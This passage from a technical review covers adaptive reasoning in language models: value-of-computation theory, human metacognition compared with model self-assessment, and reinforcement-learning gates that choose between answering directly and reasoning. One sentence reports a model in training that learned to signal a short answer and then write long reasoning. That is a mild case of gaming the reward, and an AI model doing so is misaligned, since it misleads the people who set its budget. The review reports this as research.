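A fixed rule is the simplest program of this kind. If running it takes almost no compute, the break-even condition becomes *r* > *s*, so any rule that picks fixable queries more often than chance beats random mixing. DOVA's 50-character rule would meet this condition if short queries gain even slightly less from reasoning than longer ones, though Lugoloobi and colleagues' results on query length show that this is not guaranteed.

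Another option is to learn the policy in advance. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats thinking as a series of computations, each of which carries a penalty, with a reward only when the agent stops and acts. Training on many such problems can produce a policy that is quick to apply, so most of the computation needed to decide whether to think happens before the agent is in use. If training takes as much compute as a million direct answers and the policy saves the equivalent of two direct answers per query, the savings equal the training compute after half a million queries.

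The agent can also estimate the value of one more step and stop if the step isn't worth the resources it would use. This is far easier than evaluating every possible sequence of steps, but it tends to make the agent stop too early. In a long calculation, no single line changes the answer, so an agent that looks only one line ahead won't start. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever an agent following this rule would keep thinking, the optimal policy would too. But the optimal policy can also keep thinking when this rule would have the agent stop, so the rule is more reliable as a reason to continue than as a reason to stop.

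Even so, the shortcut worked well in games. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call the one-step assumption "untenable in general". Their Othello program relied on it and still soundly beat a standard search that scored positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions.

Hay and colleagues later modified Pachi, a Go program that chooses moves by simulating the rest of the game many times. Their version stopped simulating when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with a budget of 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of games against the ordinary version. Their version also changed how the program chose which moves to simulate, which may explain some of that advantage. The stopping rule helped most at intermediate budgets,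 because stopping early led to bad moves when the budget was very small, and the saved simulations added little when it was very large.

On average, the best policy never spends more on thinking than perfect information would be worth. In the worked example, knowing the right answer would raise accuracy from 80% to 100%, so if a right answer is worth 90, average spending on thinking should stay below 20% of 90, or 18.

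This applies only to the average. Suppose an agent must choose between a slot machine that pays out half the time and another that pays out either a third or two-thirds of the time, and it can learn which only by simulating the second machine at a small cost. A simulated win followed by a simulated loss cancel out, leaving the agent with the evidence it started with. If another simulation was worth its cost at the beginning, it still is, however many the agent has already run. The optimal policy can therefore keep simulating for a very long time, although this is very unlikely. A cap on reasoning tokens may still be sensible for a language model, because a long failure to solve a problem is evidence that more reasoning won't solve it.

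A recent system from Meta shows how the cost of the decision matters in practice. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) give an agent a separate controller, which considers what to do next and whether it is worth the remaining budget. They charge the controller's model calls to the same budget as the work itself, as a fair test requires. On a set of long programming tasks, with GPT-5.5 and up to 1,200 calls per task, the agent passed 71.5% of tests on average, against 63.7% for a version that made each decision in a single call. But they also found that the overhead can hurt at small budgets, as one would expect if a good decision costs about the same whether there is much work to direct or little. (The budget counts calls, not tokens, so the two versions may not have cost the same.)

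### An early training reward based on the rule

De Sabbata and colleagues were early in applying this theory to the training of language models. They wanted a model that would reason at length only where it helped, with no separate gate to run. Their reward for a piece of reasoning *z*, on a question *x* with correct answer *y*, is

$$R = \big[\log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] - \gamma \, l(z)$$

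where π is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, *l*(*z*) is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and γ sets the price of a token. The part in brackets is how much the reasoning raises the (log) probability of the right answer. If it goes from 20% to 80%, for example, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The last term is the cost, so the reward has the same form as the value of computation.

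The training had five rounds. In each round, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning per question. The researchers scored them, discarded those that scored below the question's average, and trained the original model on the rest. The questions covered school science, common sense, grade-school mathematics and logic.

The probability of the right answer *without* reasoning is the same for all four attempts at a question, so subtracting the average cancels it out. The remainder favors reasoning that makes the right answer likely in few tokens. This is useful to train for, but it doesn't test whether reasoning beats answering directly, which is the central comparison in the 1991 formula.

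The main comparison was with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own reasoning whenever the answer comes out right, regardless of length:

| Model | Method | Rescaled accuracy | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Direct prompting | 33.5% | 0 |
| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| | Value-of-computation reward | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct prompting | 45.8% | 0 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
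| | Value-of-computation reward | 63.5% | 146 |

The new reward cut tokens by 23% and 32% without lowering accuracy. It also passes the random-mixing test, because mixing direct prompting with STaR to use the same number of output tokens would give about 44% accuracy on the smaller model and 57% on the larger one, six or seven points lower. This comparison somewhat favors the new reward, since the direct answers came from models without the extra training.

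It is harder to tell whether the models learned *when* to reason or only to reason less. De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if the model got it right with direct prompting. The smaller model's reasoning was 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% for STaR, so it did become more selective. On the larger model, the difference was almost the same as for STaR (36.0% and 35.9%). The reward shortened that model's reasoning by about 31% on both easy and hard questions, which a lower fixed setting might also have achieved.

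The larger model also scored lower than STaR on a broad multiple-choice test that was not part of the training, at 36.4% against 40.2%, while using 28% fewer tokens. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be partly due to chance. The smaller model scored slightly higher than STaR on the same test with 36% fewer tokens.

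## Human metacognitive monitoring and what language models share of it

A gate that follows the value-of-computation rule needs an estimate of how much further thinking would help. People make estimates like this all the time. Psychologists have studied them since the 1960s and now call the subject *metacognition*, or thinking about one's own thinking. Shen and Shen describe DOVA's deliberation step as a parallel to metacognition, so it matters how well human metacognition works and whether language models have anything similar.

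### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split thinking into two levels. The object level does the work, such as searching memory for the capital of Finland, and the meta level keeps a rough model of how that work is going. In *monitoring*, the meta level receives information from the object level. In *control*, it sends back decisions to start the work, continue it, change it or stop. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking into it. Control brings back no information by itself, so without monitoring a person would never find out that a search was failing.

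A student might make three such judgements around an exam:

- A *judgement of learning* is her prediction, during or after study, of whether she will still remember something she can recall now.
- A *feeling of knowing* is her sense that she knows an answer she can't recall at the moment.
- A *feeling of rightness* is how right the first answer that comes to mind feels.

The feeling of knowing is the closest of these to a gate, because it can come before the search. Nelson and Narens report that people need less time to judge whether they could answer a general-knowledge question than to recall the answer. The stronger the feeling, the longer they search before giving up. A gate also has to be quick compared with the search it controls if it is to save anything.

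### How confidence steers effort

In 2011, Valerie Thompson and colleagues tested the link between monitoring and effort with a two-response experiment. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, rated its feeling of rightness, and then took as long as they liked to reconsider. They spent longer rethinking and were more likely to change their answer when the feeling of rightness was weak than when it was strong. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) report this pattern from this and later experiments in *Meta-Reasoning*, an overview of the field.

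This is a correlation, and a hard problem could cause both the weak feeling and the long rethink. Rethinking also helped less than one might expect, because people often kept their first answer. Most correct final answers had been correct from the start.

Under Rakefet Ackerman's *diminishing criterion model*, people lower the confidence they require in an answer as time passes, and stop altogether at a time limit. In experiments from 2014, she had people rate their confidence every 15 seconds while they solved word puzzles, such as finding the word that goes with "rocking", "wheel" and "high" (it is "chair"). Confidence rose as they worked, yet the slowest answers still ended with the lowest confidence. If people worked towards a fixed target instead, say 80%, their final confidence would be about 80% however long they took, and they would never give up on a problem they couldn't solve.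 Some participants submitted answers they were only 20% sure of, even when they could respond "I don't know".

Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, adds a rule for giving up, which is that people quit when their confidence falls below a floor. In one experiment, 42 students solved multiple-choice analogies. They could submit each answer, for two points if it was right and minus two if it was wrong, or click "I don't know" for zero. They gave up on 13% of the problems:

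| Decision | Average confidence | Answers that were right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 73% | 74% | 30.1 s |
| Gave up | 30% | 30% | 32.1 s |

At these stakes, an answer is worth submitting only if it is more likely right than wrong, so on average the students gave up on the right problems. Their confidence also matched their results almost exactly. Participants in a paid online sample were somewhat overconfident about the answers they submitted (81% confidence against 74% correct). The students' confidence in submitted answers fell with time, but their confidence when they gave up did not depend on how long they had been thinking, so the threshold for giving up seems to stay constant.

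However, the students saved no time by giving up, perhaps partly because they had to pick an answer before they could opt out. A pilot study without that requirement gave broadly similar results, though.

Low confidence can thus make people think longer after a first guess but quit after a real attempt. Their choice presumably depends on whether they expect more thinking to help.

### When an easy answer feels like a right one

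Ackerman and Thompson argue that people do not observe directly whether they are right. They infer it from cues, and the judgement is only as good as the cue. The best-known cue is *fluency*, the ease with which an answer comes to mind. In one experiment, participants judged whether solutions to anagrams, equations and word puzzles were correct. They accepted a solution more often if it appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than if it appeared after 150 or 300, whether or not it was right. People also judge "HIWEN" to be an easier anagram than "HNWEI", which they can't pronounce, but it is the harder of the two. (Both make "whine".)

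This causes the most trouble when a wrong answer comes to mind easily. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. On trick questions like this, Ackerman's participants in 2014 chose "I don't know" only 7% of the time, though their success rate was about 35%. They chose it more often, about 25% of the time, on the word puzzles, which don't suggest a wrong answer in the same way, even though 55% of the answers they submitted were right.

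A judgement can also be stable without being accurate. In Nelson and Narens's first experiments, people gave very consistent feeling-of-knowing judgements, but these barely predicted which answers they would later recognize. Nelson and Narens eventually attributed this to the material, which people had barely learned. In another experiment they describe, college students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, and then recalled 49% of the items.

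### Ranking and calibration

A person can be good at monitoring in two ways. They are well *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right. They have good *sensitivity* if they are more confident when right than when wrong.

The usual measure of sensitivity is the *type-2 AUC*, which Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition*. "Type 2" means that the judgement is about one's own answers rather than the outside world. The type-2 AUC is the AUROC from earlier sections with correct answers as the positive cases, so it gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

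Suppose a model gives two right answers, with confidence of 90% and 70%, and two wrong ones, with 80% and 60%. There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher confidence in three of them, so the type-2 AUC is 0.75. If every rating drops by 50 points, the order and the AUC stay the same, but average confidence falls from 75% to 25%. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, so the model has gone from overconfident to underconfident without getting any better or worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

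For a gate, the ranking usually matters more than calibration. A developer with some past results can correct for poor calibration by moving the threshold at which the gate acts, but no threshold helps if the wrong answers are scattered evenly through the ranking.

The type-2 AUC has a weakness too, because it depends on how hard the task is. Fleming and Lau point out that someone who is purely guessing can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because the right ones are flukes. Their preferred measure, *meta-d′*, expresses the information in the confidence ratings in the same units as task performance. Dividing meta-d′ by task performance gives an efficiency score, where 1 is ideal and 0.7 means that the ratings are missing 30% of the available information. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) makes the same point about language models. If one model has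 a higher type-2 AUC than another, it may simply be better at the task. This matters when comparing the self-knowledge of two models, but not when a developer is choosing between two gates for the same model and the same queries.

### Asking a model what it knows

In an influential 2022 study, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before giving one. But according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models that state their confidence in words are mostly overconfident, and both calibration and sensitivity vary between tasks, subjects and models.

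In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and colleagues (2026) gave ten open-weight models multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering each question, the models estimated their chance of getting it right. The average correlation between their estimates and their actual chance was 0.04. Yax and colleagues then trained each model, together with a linear probe on its activations, to predict its own accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.73 on topics left out of the training.

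The 0.04 may underestimate language models in general. All ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and they had to give a number immediately, without reasoning. The comparison also changes both the training and the way confidence was measured, since the untrained models wrote their confidence and the probe read it from the trained ones. Still, the result suggests that asking a small model whether it needs help is unreliable.

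On questions unlike the training data, the trained models' confidence followed *consistency*, meaning how concentrated a model's probability is on one option, whether or not that option is correct. So the models had not simply learned to detect their own errors. Consistency and accuracy can differ widely. If a model puts 95% of its probability on one wrong option out of four and splits the rest evenly, its accuracy on that question is below 2%, but its consistency is about 0.82, on a scale where 0 is an even spread and 1 is certainty.

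For one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, confidence on medical questions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions were closer to the training ones, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.99. On the medical questions, the model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many of them because it kept choosing the same wrong option.

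That looks a lot like the human problem with fluency. Both judgements rely on a cue that usually accompanies a right answer, and both fail when a wrong answer comes easily. A gate that samples several answers and checks whether they agree, like the one in *ReAct*, fails in the same way.

### Self-knowledge or a shared sense of difficulty

A model can accurately predict whether it will answer a question correctly without having self-knowledge. It may predict failure on a question about an obscure treaty only because the question looks hard for anyone. To separate self-knowledge from a sense of general difficulty, Moran and Whiting (2026) compared models with each other in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They asked 20 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, whether they could solve each of several hundred to a thousand problems on six benchmarks, and then had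 them try. If the predictions reflect self-knowledge, a model that answered yes should tend to do better on that problem than a model that answered no.

The models' judgements of themselves were only very weakly related to their performance, and the relation disappeared after Moran and Whiting allowed for some models being better overall. Claude's judgements of itself matched Gemini's performance about as well as its own. On the factual benchmarks, the models mostly agreed on which questions were hard and differed in how readily they said yes. Their shared sense of difficulty matched performance mainly on questions that were trivial or impossible for all of them. On the questions in between, it was largely unrelated to performance.

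When reasoning models were asked whether they could solve a mathematics problem, they tried to solve it, as Moran and Whiting found by reading the models' reasoning. This explains why mathematics had looked like an exception. Attempting the problem gives a better judgement, but a gate that works this way has already used the tokens it was supposed to save.

The experiment recorded only a yes or no for each problem, so it would miss a model that was slightly more confident on the problems it was good at. Moran and Whiting avoided numerical ratings because models from different companies use the scales differently. They also cite contrary evidence from 2025 by Binder and colleagues, in which fine-tuned models predicted their own behavior better than outside observers could. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) also describes two games from the same year that test whether models act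 on their own confidence, without relying on what they say about it. The results suggested a limited ability to do so that depended on the context.

Models may contain more information about their own abilities than their self-reports convey, which would reconcile these findings. The probes that Sun and colleagues used to detect the need for a tool also suggest this, as does another result from Moran and Whiting. They trained a very simple classifier on surface features of the text in which a model reasoned about its confidence. On three of the six benchmarks, the classifier predicted success better than the model's own verdict did. A developer with enough past results could train a similar classifier on the text of a deliberation step and use the model's verdict as one clue among several.

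Confidence ratings also depend on how the question is asked. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* cites a 2026 experiment in which asking models to rate their confidence from 0 to 20, instead of the usual 0 to 100, substantially changed how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. The scale mattered because models favor round numbers.

It is less clear whether reasoning first improves the judgement. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which long reasoning raised accuracy but made models worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Moran and Whiting cite others in which calibration improved as models reasoned longer before the judgement. Both could be true, since a model's calibration can improve while it gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

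### Reasoning length and human solution times

Other researchers compare effort rather than stated confidence. If models reason longest on the problems that take people longest, both may adjust their effort to difficulty in a similar way.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares the number of reasoning tokens models use with human response times on problems that call for the most plausible explanation. Longer problems take longer to read, and problem length alone correlated with response time at 0.67, so the analysis removes the effect of length from both measures. After this correction, the relation between token count and response time was still highly significant for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B.

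*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) covers six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and judgements about causes, with 24 to 310 human participants per task. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget did not change how closely its reasoning length followed human effort. The budget seems to limit total reasoning without much changing how the model divides its tokens between easy and hard problems. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that each draw on several skills, average token use rose roughly exponentially with difficulty, and essentially every model wrote more on the harder tasks.

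So reasoning models do adjust their effort to the problem, without a separate gate. But this doesn't require monitoring. Multiplying longer numbers takes more steps whether or not a person tracks their progress. A correlation between effort and difficulty also doesn't show that the amount of effort is right, since a model can write the most on the hardest problems and still write more than it needs to for 2 plus 3.

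### Does DOVA's gate monitor anything?

Shen and Shen write that deliberating first "parallels human metacognitive monitoring", because experts assess what they know before they consult outside sources. They support this by citing *Reflexion*, a 2023 paper by Shinn and colleagues about AI agents that write comments on their failed attempts and then try again. *Reflexion* does not study human experts, and its agents reflect after an attempt rather than before it.

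They could have found some support in psychology. People make fast feeling-of-knowing judgements before they search their memory. Ackerman and Thompson also propose that people judge early whether a problem is solvable, and that this judgement determines whether they attempt it, give up or seek help. They add that research on this judgement is "still in its infancy". But the participants in the experiments by Ackerman and by Nelson and Narens were mostly students and members of the public, so the comparison with experts is a guess.

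In Nelson and Narens's terms, DOVA's gate exercises control, since it decides whether the tools run, but it is less clear whether it also monitors. Algorithm 2 gives the language model no information about how work on the answer is going, because that work hasn't started. Nelson and Narens contrast their two-level system with a mechanism that has control but no feedback, and DOVA's gate, as described, seems to be that kind of mechanism.

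The analogy has a reasonable defense. The model that deliberates can be the same one that would answer, so some information about what it can answer correctly could reach the written judgement even though no step of the algorithm supplies it. Nelson and Narens treated introspection as imperfect data that a system can still use to regulate itself. Human judgements also rely on features of the question, such as whether an anagram is pronounceable. *Metacognition in LLMs* mentions the view that models have no real metacognition and only reproduce patterns from their training data. That may be right, but it matters little to a developer as long as the judgement leads the agent to use tools for the right queries.

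People also get cues from their own attempts, such as how quickly an answer came, but a model that judges a query in advance has made no attempt. Its judgement may be just an opinion about how hard the question looks, which any other model could have given. Moran and Whiting's results suggest that this is usually the case. Shen and Shen acknowledge a related problem in how DOVA scores its finished answers. They call this scoring circular, because the model that wrote the answer also evaluates it, and suggest adding outside signals such as user feedback.

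DOVA's gate is therefore better described as an estimate of difficulty that controls tool use, since "monitoring" overstates what it does. The estimate can still be useful, because almost any model can tell that it doesn't need to search for the date of the first Moon landing but does need to search for this year's launches. It will probably be least reliable on queries that some models can answer and others can't, which are where a good gate would be most valuable.

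Letting the model answer first and then judge the answer, as in Thompson's two-response experiments, would be closer to human monitoring. Judging finished work can be much more accurate. In one test by Dahal and colleagues, a controller's verdicts on its workers' solutions had a type-2 AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.55 for the workers' own confidence. The first attempt uses tokens before the gate decides, but very few if the question is easy.

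## Training one model to choose between answering and reasoning

DOVA's deliberation step uses tokens on a separate judgement before the work begins. Reinforcement learning can train a model to make that judgement as part of its answer, so that the first token it writes determines whether it will reason. During training, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and attempts with higher rewards become more likely. De Sabbata and colleagues' reward penalised every token of reasoning. Other methods from 2025 and 2026 add an explicit option to skip reasoning.

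Shim and colleagues give a grade-school example from their When2Think model. A dog digs six holes a day for 14 days while its owner is on vacation. The owner then fills nine holes a day, but the dog digs six more every night. How many weeks does it take to fill them all? The trained model answered directly in 625 tokens: 84 holes, three fewer each day, so 28 days, or four weeks. The model it started from reasoned for 8,500 tokens, decided that the dog dug 12 holes a day, and answered eight weeks. (The direct answer still had working in it. It skipped only the separate reasoning block, where the other model kept doubting itself and starting again.)

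### The mode token

Reasoning models write their reasoning between an opening marker and a closing one. To answer directly, a model writes the closing marker immediately after the opening one. *AdaptThink* (2025) trains a model to choose, for each problem, whether to do this or reason first. *Thinkless* (2025) instead uses two special tokens, one for a short answer and one for reasoning. In both cases, a single *mode token* determines whether the model reasons before it answers.

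Choosing between answering and reasoning takes almost no extra compute, because the model makes the choice as it starts its response, which it has to do anyway. For the choice to be useful, the model only has to be better than chance at picking the queries where reasoning would correct a wrong answer.

A reward for correct answers alone would teach the model to reason before nearly every answer, since reasoning is usually at least as accurate as answering directly. *Thinkless* therefore gives a higher reward for a correct short answer than for a correct long one. *AdaptThink* rewards direct answers as long as accuracy does not fall below a reference model's.

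### Why training collapses into one mode

The main difficulty is *mode collapse*, in which the model comes to choose the same mode for every problem. Early in training, a reasoning model almost never answers directly, so there are few direct answers to reward. After that, whichever mode has a small advantage appears more often and earns more reward, until it replaces the other.

*AdaptThink* prevents this by starting each training attempt in one of the two modes with equal probability, whatever the model would have chosen. A weight then corrects for the change in how often each mode appears. If the model would have answered directly 5% of the time, direct answers become ten times as common, so each one counts a tenth as much. After training, the model chooses the mode itself.

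The usual training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), also pushes the model toward short answers. In its standard form, it averages the update for each attempt over all the attempt's tokens. A mode token in front of a 400-token answer gets 1/400 of the update, while one in front of 8,000 tokens of reasoning gets 1/8,000, which is twenty times weaker. Short answers can take over simply because the model learns to choose them faster. *Thinkless* corrects this by updating the mode token separately, with its own weight.

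GRPO also scores each attempt against the average reward for the same problem. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, point out that this can penalize correct reasoning. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are right, and the four direct ones earn 1.2 while the four reasoned ones earn 1. The average is 1.1, so the reasoned attempts fall below it and training makes them less likely.

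Sometimes, though, a gate collapses because it has nothing to learn. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) first tried a gate with a short and a long mode on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both difficulty levels, and using more tokens did not solve the puzzles that the model failed. The expected gain from longer reasoning was close to zero on every puzzle, so the gate had no pattern to learn, and it collapsed within 30 to 50 training steps under every setting they tried.

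### How When2Think sets the reward

When2Think keeps the forced sampling from *AdaptThink* and adds a reward that also controls how long the model reasons. In preparation, a reference model attempts each of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems 16 times. For each problem, α is 0.9 times the share of correct attempts, so a high α means that the problem is easy for that model. τ is the average number of tokens per attempt.

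A correct direct answer earns the whole efficiency bonus. A correct answer with reasoning, *T* tokens long in all, earns only a fraction λ of it:

$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{T\alpha}{\tau}\right)$$

The full reward is

$$r = V(1 + 0.05\,\lambda) - \alpha$$

where *V* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is 1 for a direct answer. A wrong answer earns no bonus, so the model gains nothing by being quick and wrong.

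Take an easy problem that the reference model solved 16 times out of 16 and a hard one that it solved twice:

| | Easy problem (α = 0.9) | Hard problem (α ≈ 0.11) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus kept at half the reference length | 64% | 95% |
| Bonus kept at the reference length | 41% | 89% |
| Bonus kept at twice the reference length | 17% | 80% |
| Reward for a correct direct answer | 0.150 | 0.938 |
| Reward for correct reasoning at the reference length | 0.120 | 0.932 |
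| Reward for a wrong answer | −0.900 | −0.113 |

Reasoning at the usual length loses most of the bonus on the easy problem but very little on the hard one. Even the full bonus adds only a twentieth as much reward as a right answer, so accuracy still affects the reward much more than brevity does. Answering directly earns more on average only if it is right at least 97% as often as reasoning on the easy problem, and at least 99.5% as often on the hard one.

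Subtracting α would make no difference in standard GRPO, because α is the same for every attempt at a problem. Shim and colleagues instead compare rewards across problems in a training batch. A correct answer to the hard problem then scores far above the average, even after long reasoning, while a correct answer to the easy one does not. This protects long solutions to hard problems from the kind of penalty that Xu and colleagues describe.

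### What the gate in When2Think contributes

Shim and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American high-school competition, and on GSM-Plus, about 9,000 altered grade-school problems, some with irrelevant details added. The scores are Pass@3, the best of three attempts:

| Model (1.5 billion parameters) | AIME 2024: Pass@3 | AIME 2024: tokens | GSM-Plus: Pass@3 | GSM-Plus: tokens |
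|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0% | 14,195 | 79.4% | 590 |
| When2Think | 56.0% | 10,236 | 85.7% | 1,052 |
| When2Think without forced sampling | 57.3% | 10,046 | 86.8% | 1,652 |
| DeepScaleR-Preview, which has no gate | 58.0% | 8,473 | 85.4% | 1,358 |
| AdaptThink | 44.7% | 5,806 | 83.6% | 716 |
| Thinkless | 46.7% | 11,023 | 85.8% | 1,799 |

The result they emphasize is the one on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose by ten points and token use fell by 28%. The gate had no part in it. When2Think chose to reason on every AIME problem, so the improvement must come from the control of reasoning length and from the extra training in mathematics. The version without forced sampling, which always reasons, did about as well. So did DeepScaleR-Preview, which learned from the same problems and used 17% fewer tokens than When2Think. (With 30 problems, two points is less than one problem.)

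The gate did matter on GSM-Plus, where the model answered 40% of the problems directly. It got 93.0% of those right, against 80.8% of the ones it reasoned about, so it was picking out the easier problems. Compared with the version that always reasons, the gate cut tokens by 36% and lowered accuracy by about one point. However, the model still used almost twice as many tokens as it did before training.

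The model also reasoned more often on harder problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. It reasoned on about 20% of level 1 problems and over 70% of level 5 problems. Token use fell by almost half at level 1 and by a third at level 5. Accuracy rose from 92.1% to 95.8% at level 1 and hardly changed at level 5.

Training had a different effect on a larger version with 7 billion parameters, which improved from 60.0% to 68.7% on AIME 2024 but used 8% more tokens than before. *AdaptThink* reached 68.0% at this size with 15% fewer tokens than When2Think, so When2Think's large advantage over it in the smaller model nearly disappeared. Shim and colleagues trained each model only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

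### Training only the first token

Reinforcement learning on long reasoning takes a lot of compute because each update covers thousands of tokens. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, avoid almost all of this computation with a method called Root-token Policy Optimization. The method first fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers in both modes. Reinforcement learning then updates only the mode token and treats the rest of the response as fixed. They estimate that, for an 8-billion-parameter model, this takes about 2% of the compute AdaptThink's training needs.

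The model attempts each question eight times directly and eight times after reasoning. The reward for each mode is the number of its attempts that succeed, with about 6% extra for direct answers. The training then compares that reward with how the same mode did on other questions. If direct answers did unusually well on a question, the model becomes more likely to answer questions like it directly.

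The model assigns a probability to the token that starts a direct answer, and a developer can set the threshold above which the system uses direct mode. Kim and colleagues tested this on MATH-500 with a fine-tuned model of 1.5 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the system used direct mode for 62 of the 500 problems, and overall accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 83.6% for the original model. At 0.70, it used direct mode for 155 problems, and accuracy fell to 82.2%. Changing the threshold requires no new training, so one model can serve customers with different budgets.

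### Three modes instead of two

After the failure on Countdown, Kassenaar and colleagues moved to competition mathematics, where problems vary far more in how much reasoning they need. Their new gate chooses between answering as quickly as possible, reasoning briefly and reasoning at length. A correct answer starts at 1.3 points in the quickest mode and 1.2 in the brief one, and loses value with every token. In the long mode it is always worth 1 point. A correct answer therefore scores highest in the quickest mode up to about 800 tokens, in the brief mode from there to about 3,000, and in the long mode beyond that.

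Rewards like these were not enough on Countdown. The model learned to signal a short answer and then write about 1,000 tokens, as many as in the long mode. Kassenaar and colleagues therefore added hard token limits in training, counting an answer as wrong if it comes after 1,024 tokens in the quickest mode or 3,000 in the brief one. They also nudge the model towards using each mode a third of the time, but phase this out late in training.

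The gate's choices tracked the difficulty levels of MATH-500, even though training never used those levels. It sent most level 1 problems and few level 5 problems to the quickest mode, and did the opposite with the long mode. Training cut token use on MATH-500 by 41% and lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 78.2%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it cut token use by 76% but lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 78.1%. These figures are averages over three training runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

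### Protecting correct reasoning

Xu and colleagues calculate the usual GRPO score from correctness alone, then add a small bonus for correct direct answers. In the example with eight correct attempts, the direct ones get the bonus and the reasoned ones get zero instead of a penalty. The method also reduces the advantage that short responses have in the updates and multiplies the weight of the mode token by ten. Without the tenfold weight, the share of direct answers barely changed during training.

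Their models get far more training before reinforcement learning than the others do. They learn from about 600,000 reasoned solutions and 600,000 direct ones, written by two much larger models. Across MATH-500 and two years of AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model was on average 3.6 points more accurate than a model that always reasons, and it used 44% fewer tokens. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was 3.7 points more accurate and used 41% fewer tokens.

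### Do these gates beat random mixing?

Since these three methods come with results for the fixed modes, it is possible to calculate what random mixing would achieve with the same number of tokens. Each cell gives accuracy and then tokens per answer:

| Method, model and test | Always direct | Always reasoning | With the gate | Random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token only, Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 and AIME | 43.4%, 3,308 | 78.6%, 11,970 | 62.0%, 9,202 | 67.4% |
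| First token only, Exaone4-1.2B, same tests | 37.6%, 2,216 | 62.9%, 14,356 | 48.2%, 5,237 | 43.9% |
| Three modes, 1.5B, MATH-500 | 66.8%, 1,096 | 80.2%, 4,507 | 78.2%, 2,810 | 75.1% |
| Three modes, 1.5B, GSM8K | 75.7%, 336 | 83.7%, 1,665 | 78.1%, 459 | 76.4% |
| Three modes, 1.5B, AIME | 12.1%, 3,768 | 26.4%, 11,881 | 24.9%, 10,716 | 24.6% |
| Stable Adaptive Thinking, 7B, MATH-500 | 75.1%, 1,890 | 90.6%, 8,309 | 92.4%, 3,403 | 78.8% |
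| Stable Adaptive Thinking, 7B, AIME 2024 | 25.5%, 10,464 | 65.6%, 29,936 | 69.2%, 17,762 | 40.5% |

The three-mode gate provides the cleanest evidence that a model can learn when to reason. Kassenaar and colleagues trained the fixed-mode models on the same data with the same settings, so the comparison mostly isolates the choice of mode. The gate beats random mixing by three points on MATH-500 and nearly two on GSM8K. On AIME the two score about the same, as expected, since almost every problem there needs long reasoning.

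Root-token Policy Optimization beats random mixing on Exaone4-1.2B but loses to it by about five points on Qwen3-8B, where it struggles with hard problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B reasoned on 56% of the problems and got 52.9% right. Reasoning on a random 56% would give 53.0%, if fine-tuning didn't change the accuracy of either mode. Kim and colleagues call the link between the first token's probability and correctness weak, and recommend using the trained model as an adjustable gate, not as a replacement for the fine-tuned one.

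Stable Adaptive Thinking's margins are far too large for the gate alone to explain. On AIME 2025, the larger model answered only 9.6% of problems directly but used 43% fewer tokens than the model that always reasons, so most of the saving must come from shorter reasoning. The model that always reasons seems to have had no reinforcement learning, which would explain much of the difference in accuracy. Kassenaar and colleagues found that training alone, with every answer in the long mode, made their model slightly more accurate on MATH-500 and reduced the number of tokens it used.

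The same training method can also produce models that answer directly at very different rates. In Shim and colleagues' tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with *AdaptThink* answered 48% of AIME 2024 problems directly. When Xu and colleagues applied the method to their own starting model of that size, the share was 4%. A developer who adopts one of these methods cannot assume that it will reproduce the published split between direct answers and reasoning.

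### Cutting reasoning costs most on hard problems

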